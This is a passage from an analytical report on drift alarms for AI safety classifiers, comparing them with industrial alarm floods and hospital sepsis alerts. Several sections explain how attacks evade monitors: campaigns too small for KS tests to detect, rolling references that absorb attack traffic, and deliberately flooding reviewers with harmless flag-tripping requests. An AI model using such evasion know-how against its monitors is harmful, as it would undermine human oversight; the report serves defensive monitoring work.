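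By this standard the alarm detected 694 of the 800 changes, or 86.8%. None of the 106 failures was an outright miss. In 68 streams the alarm sounded before the change, and in 45 it sounded on the paired stream, with seven streams in both groups. Leong later fixed an error in how the program handled tied scores and reran all 800 streams, which changed the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

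The mean detection delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives the mean delay for each classifier and shift, averaged over both windows and rounded to whole items.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long contexts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
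| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

ShieldGemma's alarm took three times as long as DeBERTa's to react to paraphrased requests, but it reacted faster than DeBERTa's to requests with machine-optimised suffixes. The delay measured for one classifier and one type of shift therefore does not reliably predict the delay for any other combination.

False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. The alarm went off on 5.6% of the paired harmless streams of 500 prompts each, ranging from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with ten million items a day would handle 20,000 streams of that length, so at the same rate it would have about 1,100 false alarms a day. The true rate could be higher, because the paired streams reused prompts from the streams used to set the threshold.

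Leong tested the DeBERTa alarm on a more varied harmless stream of general prompts, code, creative writing and conversations. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, but recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample brought them down to 2.6%. Even this stream was milder than real traffic, because Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

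These experiments track an alarm while the traffic changes, whereas earlier sections compared test sets. The change is artificial, though, because the traffic goes from entirely harmless to entirely shifted at a single item. When Leong instead phased in paraphrased requests over 50 items, the DeBERTa alarm took 94 items to react. When the phase-in lasted 200 items, the alarm took 210 items to react and missed one change in ten.

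### A change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

Leong cautions that the experiment measures how well the alarm detects a change in scores, not a drop in accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted prompts mostly harmful, so a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would still have set off the alarm, probably sooner than a poor one would.

The long-context prompts show that an alarm can have little to do with harm. Leong placed harmful passages inside long harmless documents, but the test program cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 prompts contained only the harmless part. The alarm still went off within 25 to 47 items on average, because the surrounding text was enough to change the scores. The paraphrases were also flawed, since 14% to 20% of a reviewed sample were refusals by the model that was supposed to do the paraphrasing.

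Accuracy can also fall while the distribution of scores stays almost the same. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested gave near-zero scores to the attacks they missed. If a classifier also gives most harmless prompts near-zero scores, an increase in such attacks barely changes the distribution, so a drift alarm has little change to detect.

The alternative is to track errors directly, which requires labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of human labels with a second model's judgements. In one experiment, at step 200, a question-answering model began to receive questions it couldn't answer. Its true error risk passed the allowed limit at step 280, and the alarm went off at about step 500, compared with 530 for the baseline method. This kind of alarm tracks the errors developers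 care about, but here it went off about 220 steps after the model passed the limit.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using a score alarm to decide when to label a fresh sample, then using the labels to check whether the miss rate or the false-alarm rate has changed. An alarm alone is weak grounds for retuning a monitor.

### Why a small campaign can stay invisible

Suppose that a share *e* of the traffic changes and the rest stays the same. If $F_0$ is the old distribution of scores and *G* is the distribution for the changed items, the new distribution is $(1-e)F_0 + eG$, so

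$$\left| F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_0(x) \right| = e \left| G(x) - F_0(x) \right| \le e$$

If new items make up a fraction *e* of traffic, the underlying gap can't exceed *e*, however unusual those items look, because two shares can't differ by more than 1. A campaign that makes up 1% of traffic can create a gap of at most 0.01.

Random variation between samples is much larger than that. For samples of *n* and *m* scores, a single KS comparison at the 5% level needs a gap of about

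$$1.36 \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

With two samples of 100 scores, the required gap is about 0.19. A campaign affecting less than 19% of the traffic therefore usually goes undetected, even if its scores look nothing like ordinary ones. For a campaign affecting 1% of the traffic to reach the required gap, each sample needs about 37,000 scores. An alarm that checks after every item needs a higher threshold than a single comparison, so it needs even more data.

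The sample size grows with 1/*e*². A service that handles ten million items a day receives 37,000 scores in about five minutes, so it could in principle detect a 1% change that quickly. But a campaign of 1,000 items a day would be only 0.01% of its traffic, and detecting it would take samples of about 370 million scores, or 37 days of traffic. Harmless traffic would almost certainly drift by more than 0.01% in that time.

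A larger reference improves detection up to a point. In one of Leong's experiments, where the shifted share of traffic rose to 30%, the alarm detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with a reference of 100 scores and in all 10 with a reference of 500. But a larger reference does not reduce the noise in the window, so even with an unlimited reference, a window of 100 scores needs a gap of about 0.14 for detection.

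Not every alarm shares this limit of the KS test. Suppose that 0.1% of ordinary items score above 0.5, as does every item in a campaign that makes up 1% of traffic. Among 1,000 items, the campaign raises the number of high scores from about 1 to about 11, so a simple count would detect it. But a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would already be flagging that campaign. A campaign whose items score like ordinary traffic is harder to detect, and counting high scores works no better on it than the KS test.

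A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, gathers evidence over a longer period. It adds up how far each score exceeds its usual level, minus a fixed allowance, so small excesses can build up over hundreds of items. The total cannot fall below zero. In Leong's simulations, the KS alarm with a window of 100 needed about 20% of the traffic to change before it caught 80% of cases, which is close to the limit derived above. CUSUM needed only 4% to change for the same detection rate, but took about 930 items. On mixed harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate rose towards 100% in one run and barely moved from 6% in another, and Leong has not reconciled the two results.

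Sandoval and Topcu tested a drift alarm under a slower change. The alarm runs a CUSUM on how often their probes flag the classifier's verdict as likely to be wrong. After 2,000 ordinary items, they steadily raised the share of items from an unfamiliar category of harm from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 items from the new category had arrived. A KS alarm on the classifier's own scores also caught all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, or after about 570 such items. It had no false alarms on 90 clean streams, while the CUSUM alarm had 14. Many developers would accept a slightly later alarm to avoid those false alarms.

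Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, because harmless traffic drifts and a frozen reference will eventually raise false alarms. But a rolling reference also takes in attack traffic, which creates another blind spot. Sandoval and Topcu ran attack campaigns one after another, adding each to the reference once they had repaired the probes. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm. Without an alarm nobody labelled a sample, so nobody could tell whether that campaign had done any damage.

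Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found something similar in forecasting models that keep learning after deployment. The updated model adapted to a lasting change and its errors soon looked normal again, while those of the original frozen model stayed high. A developer who uses a rolling reference could keep the original reference as a second comparison for the same reason.

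### Windows that straddle a change

Just after a change, a sliding window contains items from both before and after it. Suppose a monitor's miss rate jumps from 5% to 60%, and the window holds 70 harmful items from before the jump and 30 from after it. The expected miss rate in the window is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%, which is wrong for both periods. This pooled rate will keep rising until the last old item leaves the window, even though the monitor's real miss rate changed only once.

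Drift alarms are slow for the same reason. If the old and new scores are a distance *g* apart, a window of *w* items with *k* new ones has a gap of roughly *gk*/*w*, and the alarm goes off when this gap reaches the threshold. If the scores are completely separate (*g* = 1), the alarm needs about 19 new items with a window of 100 and 27 with a window of 200, using the thresholds for a single comparison. The longer window reacts more slowly to a large change, but it can detect a change that affects only 14% of the traffic, compared with 19% for the shorter one. A burst of 15 unusual items would probably go unnoticed with either window.

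Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes Under Stochastic Switching*, analyze the errors that occur when a window straddles a switch, in a simpler setting. A process alternates between two regimes with different average scores, and an observer averages the last *m* scores and guesses the regime whose average is closer. They prove that if a window contains one switch, the guess is wrong exactly half the time, averaged over every position of the switch and both directions.

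The proof pairs each window with its mirror image. For example, a window with three scores from regime A followed by seven from regime B is paired with one that has seven from B followed by three from A. Both contain the same mix of scores, so the observer guesses "B" equally often in each. That guess is right in the first window, where B is the current regime, and wrong in the second, where A is. The two error rates therefore always add up to 1.

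It follows that the overall error is at most

$$\bar P(m) + \bar s\,\frac{m-1}{2}$$

where $\bar P(m)$ is the error from noise when the window contains no switch, and $\bar s$ is the chance of a switch at each item. The first term shrinks as the window grows, and the second increases. The table applies the formula to regimes whose averages are one standard deviation apart, with a 1% chance of a switch at each item.

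| Window length | Error from noise | Error from straddling | Upper limit on total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.2% | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| 14 | 3.1% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 24.5% | 24.5% |

A window of 14 gives the lowest limit and had an error of 8.7% in simulation. Giving recent scores more weight improves on this. In simulations with rare switches, exponentially declining weights had an error 3% to 11% above the best possible method's, compared with 15% to 38% for equal weights.

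Developers can't use these figures to set the window for a safety monitor. The theory assumes that the observer knows the average score in each regime, which a developer facing a new kind of attack does not. It also assumes that scores are independent within a regime, but the scores of successive turns in a conversation are not. The trade-off itself is still general. A live alarm has only past items to work with, while a later review can also use the items that followed. In the same simulations, windows centred on the moment in question cut the error by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0, so a developer reconstructing when a change began should use items from both before and after it.

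### Missing scores and mismatched clocks

Monitoring can fail even if the traffic stays the same, because the monitor may return no score. Reasoning models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and this usually counts towards the limit on the length of the reply. Leong asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score, because the reasoning used up the limit. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 299 valid scores out of 300 and separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly.

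Between those extremes, the failure rate depended on the prompt. For o3, half the replies were valid at a cap of 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 tokens for harmful prompts with optimised suffixes. At a cap of 80 tokens, the fitted curve implies that more than 99% of the harmless prompts would receive valid scores, but only about 13% of the harmful prompts did. A developer who checked the system on routine traffic would see almost no failures. Leong did not establish whether the prompts' harmfulness, length or suffixes caused the difference.

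The effect of an empty reply depends on how the software handles it. Leong's program recorded it as 1.0, the highest risk, so 12 of 31 models in an early test appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. A program with the opposite default would have let all of those prompts through. Counting empty replies as a separate kind of failure avoids both mistakes, but only if the developer also checks how often empty replies occur on harmful prompts.

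Timing causes a different failure. Some monitors of AI agents add up signs of trouble and let the total fade with the clock. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, found that such a monitor can be either always on or always off, depending on how fast the agent works. The simplest version that Modgil tested updates its total *s* after each action:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{old}} \times 2^{-\Delta t/150} + 0.15\,e$$

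Here Δ*t* is the number of seconds since the last action, and *e* is 1 if the action produced an error and 0 otherwise. The total can't exceed 1, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the total reaches 0.7.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's actions produce errors, no matter how often it acts, which adds an average of 0.045 to the total per action. If the agent acts every second, the total fades by only about 0.5% between actions. It climbs to the cap and stays near it, so the alarm is always on. If the agent acts once a minute, the total fades by 24% between actions and settles around 0.19, so the alarm almost never goes off.

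Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent through a more elaborate monitor with the same 150-second half-life. With one second between actions, the total crossed the threshold in all 20 runs and stayed above it. It crossed in one run with 60 seconds between actions, and in none with 150 seconds or more. In five live runs, the median gap was 1.53 seconds, short enough to keep the alarm on constantly. But those runs used a small, fast model. In a later comparison with leading models in a production system, the agents acted more slowly and the sessions were too short for the total to reach its cap.

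A CUSUM that counts actions instead of seconds gave the same alarms at every speed, but a typical run still had about 26. An alarm that goes off only when the total rises past the threshold, and resets only after a clear fall, went off at most three times in any run. On the one run with human labels, however, it did not go off at the points where people would have stepped in.

The time a drift alarm takes to go off also depends on the speed of the traffic. A delay of 40 items lasts four seconds at ten items a second and 40 minutes at one item a minute.

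### Conformal guarantees after a shift

Conformal methods are designed to keep the error rate at or below a chosen level, however good or bad the classifier is. In the standard version, a developer gives each labelled example a score, which is one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. The 90th percentile of these scores becomes the limit. For a new item, the method scores each possible label in the same way and lists those within the limit. The list may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. If the new items resemble the labelled examples, the list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. Leong's system passes an item on as undecided when the list contains both labels or neither.

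Like a pooled error rate, a conformal guarantee is only an average over all items, so it can hide a complete failure on harmful ones. For example, if 1% of items are harmful, a method that is right on 91% of harmless items and on no harmful ones is still right on 90% of items overall.

After a shift, the guarantee no longer holds even on average. It requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new items together would make no statistical difference. Xie points out that this assumption is hard to justify for a deployed language model, because users adapt to earlier answers, the documents it retrieves change, and developers update it. The limit is a percentile of the old data, so nothing ensures that 90% of the new items fall within it.

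Leong measured how far coverage fell when paraphrased harmful requests arrived. Coverage is the share of items whose list contains the correct label, and the target was 90%.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

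New wording explains only part of this fall. The labelled examples were all harmless and the shifted ones all harmful, so the test also changed the class of the items. A limit based only on harmless examples carries no guarantee for harmful ones.

Reweighting is meant to restore the guarantee without new labels. It gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic and recomputes the limit. To estimate the resemblance, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old examples from new ones using the classifier's internal representation of each text. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly. As a result, no old example counted as similar to the new traffic, and all of them received the same minimum weight. The limit hardly changed, and the program gave no warning that the correction had failed.

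The cause was partly the size of the representations, which contain 768 to 4,096 numbers per text. With that many numbers and only a few hundred examples, a model can find some combination that separates almost any two groups. Compressing each representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the effect on coverage for other shifts, or count how often the lists contained both labels, which matters because a method that always lists both has perfect coverage but is useless.

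Reweighting also needs a sample of the new traffic, so it can't help with items that arrive before the drift alarm goes off or while the sample is building up. The old limit is most misleading during this period. Xie suggests developers may need to suspend the old guarantee after an alarm and rebuild it for the new traffic.

Some drift alarms are themselves conformal and rely on the same assumption, that the scores are exchangeable. Such an alarm works like a running bet that the new scores no longer look like the old ones, and it goes off when the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. If the assumption holds, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most 5%. Han and colleagues tested this guarantee in simulations with no harmful change. The alarm went off in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every score used fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when each score shared 95 of its 96 data points with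 the one before.

Han and colleagues studied forecasting models, but a monitor that rescores an agent's whole transcript after every step also produces overlapping scores. In their simulation, spacing the scores far enough apart to remove the overlap restored the guarantee, but the alarm could then use only one score in every 96.

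## Alarms in industrial plants and hospitals during upsets

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants measure alarm systems separately during steady operation and during upsets, when the process leaves its normal state. An alarm usually goes off when a measurement, such as a pressure or a tank level, crosses a preset limit, and an operator in a control room has to respond. A single fault can push many measurements past their limits within minutes, so operators receive the most alarms during upsets, when they also have the least time to read them.

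### Alarm floods and the targets for them

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body of chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and treats the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) warns that an overwhelmed operator can miss or ignore the important alarms.

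Two documents set most of the targets. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a group of industrial companies. Its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and updated in 2016, and it is the basis of an international standard, IEC 62682. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) points out that IEC 62682 contains requirements, while EEMUA 191 is guidance, so no plant can claim to "comply" with it.

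The IChemE Safety Centre's 2021 guidance combines their targets and sorts them by the state of the plant.

| Measure | Plant state | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | Stable | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long period, such as 24 hours | Stable | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | Upset | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
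| Share of time in flood | Upset | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The steady target gives an operator about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the measurement start to recover. For upsets, ABB cites the same figure from both documents, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. Opinions differ on the exact limits. Dunn and Sands, who have both chaired the committee behind ISA-18.2, write in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that an average of six alarms an hour is acceptable and about twelve is the most an operator can manage, but that the type of process matters.

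A long-run average alarm rate barely reflects upsets. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where operators dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day. Investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift during an incident, or about 118 every ten minutes. Averaged over a year, those alarms would add only about 23 a day.

Beebe, Ferrer and Logerot argue in *Alarm Floods and Their Connection to Plant Incidents* that reviewing a plant's alarms one by one can lower the average number but doesn't help operators in a flood, because floods happen mostly when the process changes state. Their text is a 2012 conference abstract and gives no data, but a single alarm can illustrate the mechanism. Dunn and Sands describe an alarm that reports whenever a pump is not running, even if the operators stopped it on purpose. In one survey they cite, about 30% of the alarms that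 had stayed on for more than a day were on equipment that nobody needed at the time. Like a frozen threshold, the alarm's setting suits one state of the plant and is wrong in another.

Plants can change alarm settings to match their operating state. ABB lists alarms tied to the operating mode among its advanced methods, and Dunn and Sands note that in batch production an alarm's priority often has to change from one step to the next. This works best if the control system can identify the plant's state, as it usually can in a planned startup, but an unexpected fault is harder to plan for.

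An alarm system's false-alarm rate in routine use also affects how operators respond to real alarms during an upset. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who receive too many alarms in stable periods stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them.

These targets limit how many alarms reach an operator, so they measure workload rather than error rates. A system could meet all of them by failing to report faults, and it could exceed them during a flood in which every alarm is correct. The standards are still a precedent for measuring each regime separately.

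### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff had faced a "barrage of alarms" for five hours before the accident.

The alarms were one of several causes of the accident. HSE's short summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays gave operators no proper overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. Fewer alarms might have given the operators more time to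 question the valve reading, but would not have corrected it.

Five hours is about 0.7% of a 30-day month, so even if the alarm system had been in flood for all five hours, a plant with no other floods that month would have met the later target of under 1%. The target for the highest number of alarms in ten minutes would have been more informative.

Citing the accident, ABB's presentation recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, with a very few above that, so that operators can find the urgent ones. Many plants are far from this distribution. Dunn and Sands report that reviews have changed as many as 80% of a plant's priorities, mostly to lower ones.

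### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

A limit alarm can't catch an attacker who alters readings but keeps them within the plant's normal limits. Researchers have built detectors for such attacks and usually test them on simulated plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested eleven of these detectors on a simulator and a real facility.

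The simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical plant with 53 channels of readings and commands. The real facility was a test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, altered recordings of normal operation to imitate attacks at four levels of severity, using the same rules for both processes. Most of the results are for the second level, where readings often move far from normal but stay within the permitted range.

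The detectors fall into four families. Classical detectors use established statistics, such as how far a set of readings departs from its usual pattern. Neural detectors learn to reconstruct or forecast the readings. Dependency detectors learn which readings normally move together, and causal detectors try to learn which readings drive others.

Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1% before seeing any results. The detectors take readings every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a detector that decides at every reading would raise about three false alarms a day. At 1%, it would raise about 29. The steady target of one alarm every ten minutes allows an operator 144 a day, so a single detector at 0.1% would use about 2% of that allowance.

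For each disturbance, the table shows the recall of the best detector in each family, first on the simulator and then on the real plant.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow made to oscillate | 100% → 6% | 34% → 1% | 84% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% → 100% | 1% → 12% | 1% → 2% | 100% → 65% |
| Control loop made unstable | 100% → 100% | 90% → 1% | 95% → 2% | 100% → 100% |
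| Linked readings moved together | 100% → 100% | 41% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 83% → 9% |
| Sensors made less precise | 100% → 100% | 79% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 7% |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sensor drift with gaps | 100% → 100% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 17% |

Recall on the simulator did not reliably predict recall on the plant. The neural family did worst on the plant, where its recall never exceeded 12%. The classical family kept its perfect score on five of the seven disturbances, but its recall on oscillating flow fell from 100% to 6%. This one kind of attack accounted for the whole fall in the family's average over the seven, from 86% to 72%, which could be mistaken for a modest general decline.

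The figures make the classical family look somewhat better than it is, because it has four detectors in the table and each of the others has two, which gives it more chances of containing a good one. An operator would also have to choose detectors before knowing which attack was coming. One classical detector, which looks for sudden changes in the readings, did no better than chance on the plant when the attack shifted readings by a constant amount. It did worse than chance when the attack froze a sensor, because a frozen sensor varies less than a healthy one. Another, which compares the readings with their usual pattern, separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly.

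An operator may still notice an attack when a detector's recall is low. Blakely measures recall as the share of altered readings that a detector flags, and a disturbance lasting an hour covers 120 readings. A detector with 10% recall could flag 12 of them, and one flag might be enough to alert the operator.

Blakely trained each detector separately on normal data from each process and set a separate threshold for each process, so the fall in recall happened even with local tuning. The false-alarm rate might not hold in later use, because Blakely estimated it on data that the detectors had already seen in training.

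The detectors' ranking carried over from one process to the other better than their recall did. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the rank correlation between the two processes (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.54, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.67. About 22% of detector pairs swapped places. The evidence is fairly weak because the comparison has only ten detectors. An analysis restricted to the second level of severity also gave an average correlation of only 0.23, which could easily be due to chance. Blakely claims that the association is positive, but not that it is statistically significant.

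The detectors' ranking changed more between attacks than between plants. The median correlation between two disturbances on the same process was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with 0.60 between the two processes under the same disturbance. Testing a detector on the wrong attack may therefore mislead an operator more than testing it on the wrong plant.

Blakely's results don't show why recall was lower on the real plant. The two processes differ in their equipment and channels as well as in being simulated or real, and the rules for altering the readings changed them by different amounts on each. A simulator of the sodium loop itself would have been a cleaner comparison.

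The study also does not test transitions. Blakely divided the plant's record into 2,796 segments and labelled 96.4% of them as steady and 3.4% as transient. None was a startup, a shutdown or a period of trouble, and the simulator ran at steady state by design. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse in a plant that often changes state, because a detector with a fixed definition of normal operation would no longer fit, and the neural detectors' greater flexibility might be useful. The data contain almost nothing to check this prediction against.

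The fixed false-alarm rate has the same limitation, because it pools steady and transient periods. Suppose transients also made up 3.4% of the readings. A detector that never gave a false alarm in steady operation could flag 2.9% of harmless readings in transients and still have a pooled rate of 0.1%. That would be about 3.5 false alarms an hour during a transient, when the operator would probably already be busy.

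Blakely kept every regime in the training data because a detector trained only on steady operation will flag transients as abnormal. Such a detector would appear to detect any attack that occurred during a transient. A test of recall during transitions therefore needs harmless transitions as well as attacked ones, just as the injection probes in an earlier section needed clean twins.

### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

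Hospitals have week-by-week figures from before and after a sudden change, which Blakely's record lacks. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use software from Epic Systems to warn of it. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospitals used an alert threshold of 6, and many others used 5 or 6, according to Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the university, in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

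Wong, Cao and colleagues counted these alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (JAMA Network Open, 2021). They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 throughout, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
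|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week starting 21 days before the first case to the week starting 21 days after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

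In the second week, the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise, but the total number of alerts was slightly lower than in the first week because there were fewer patients. A hospital that tracked only the total would have seen nothing unusual until the third week. The share then levelled off at 23%, so the transition in this case lasted about a month.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients, but that can't explain the whole increase. If only patients without alerts had left and nothing else had changed, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from higher scores for similar patients.

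The study measured alert volume and, as Wong and colleagues state, did not evaluate accuracy. The same rise in alerts could accompany much better or much worse precision. Suppose that before the pandemic 3% of patients had sepsis, and that the model had 60% recall and a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. It would then flag about 9.4% of patients, and about 19% of its alerts would be correct. The table shows two invented ways for the share of patients flagged to reach 20.5%, the unrounded figure three weeks after the first case.

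| What changed | Patients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the pandemic) | 9.4% | 19% |
| Sepsis rose from 3% to 24% of patients | 20.5% | 71% |
| The false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% to 19.3% | 20.5% | 9% |

In the first case the hospital needs more staff to respond to the alerts, and in the second it needs to retune or replace the model. The actual situation could also be any mix of the two. As with a drift alarm, the hospital could find out only by checking the alerts against true labels, here the patients' actual diagnoses.

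A later study of the same model did measure accuracy, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to IHPI's article of the same title. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. This makes a real loss of accuracy in spring 2020 more plausible, because hospitals then had sicker patients on average. But the analysis compares hospitals with one another, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell as COVID-19 arrived.

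The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 without waiting for an accuracy study, because nurses reported too many of them. This was between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Singh said the nurses found the level "untenable". Wong and colleagues do not report that any of the other hospitals paused their alerts. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in larger hospitals, but the results varied more among smaller ones.

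Pausing the alerts left patients dependent on staff noticing sepsis without the model, a drawback the study can't measure. Pausing may still have been the better choice if nurses were already ignoring most alerts, or if responding took time away from other care. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and that the usual response to a sepsis alert is meant for bacterial infections and may not suit COVID-19.

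### How far the comparison with AI monitors goes

AI developers who send a monitor's flags to human reviewers face the same limit on attention as refineries and hospitals. They also set thresholds in advance, usually on data from calmer conditions. With an unchanged threshold of 6, the sepsis model produced a tolerable number of alerts in February 2020 and too many in April. A monitor with a fixed threshold could likewise produce too many flags after a new product launch, and the first sign might be complaints from reviewers.

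The industrial numbers don't transfer to AI monitoring, because the alarms differ in kind. During an upset, a plant operator often gets many correct alarms with one cause and has to find it. A reviewer of AI misuse is more likely to get many false flags and a few real ones, because harmful requests are rare. Grouping related alarms helps the operator a lot, but it helps the reviewer only if the false flags also share a cause, such as a popular new kind of harmless request.

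The comparison fails most clearly for deliberate attacks. People who attack AI systems can probe a monitor and keep whatever gets past it, whereas a failing valve doesn't respond to the alarm system and the coronavirus didn't spread in ways designed to keep sepsis scores low. Blakely's disturbances imitate attacks but don't adapt to a detector, and Blakely warns that the results do not estimate how well an attacker who could query the detector would do.

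Attackers could also cause an alarm flood on purpose. In the first section's example, a monitor raised 10,900 flags a day and reviewers had time to open about 6,000. An attacker who sent 10,000 harmless requests in a day, worded to trip the monitor, would increase traffic by only 0.1%, but the reviewers would open 29% of the flags instead of 55%. Limits on each account would make this harder unless the attacker spread the requests over thousands of accounts.

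Plant staff know when they are about to start up a unit and can prepare alarm settings for the startup. A developer likewise knows when it is about to release a new model or change a policy, and could test the monitor on the new conditions beforehand. Attack campaigns come without warning. The pandemic also came without warning for most hospitals, which is why Michigan learned of its problem from its nurses.

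## What AI developers report about their monitors

Plant operators can compare their alarm figures with shared targets for steady periods and upsets, but AI developers each choose which figures to publish about their monitors. Those figures often come from different regimes. To interpret a figure, readers need to know what traffic it covers and who or what decided which items were harmful.

### Ordinary traffic and paid attackers

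Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version with two stages. A probe on Claude's activations checks every exchange, and a probe combined with a separate classifier judges the exchanges that the first stage flags.

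Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting the answers. The paper describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, measured over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A flag rate and a refusal rate on harmless queries are different quantities, because some flags are correct. With π for the base rate, *t* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the flag rate is

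$$\text{flag rate} = \pi t + (1-\pi) f$$

The first term can't be negative, so *f* is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π. If harmful requests are rare, the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.05%. But the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier misses, since a classifier that never flagged anything would miss all of them and have a flag rate of zero.

A monthly average can also hide a high flag rate during a transition. If the system had flagged 0.5% of traffic on its first day and 0.034% on each of the next 29, the average would still be about 0.05%. The announcement gives no daily figures. A shadow deployment also leaves out users' reactions to refusals, such as rewording a question and trying again. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from an earlier deployment, so a change in traffic could explain some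 of the drop.

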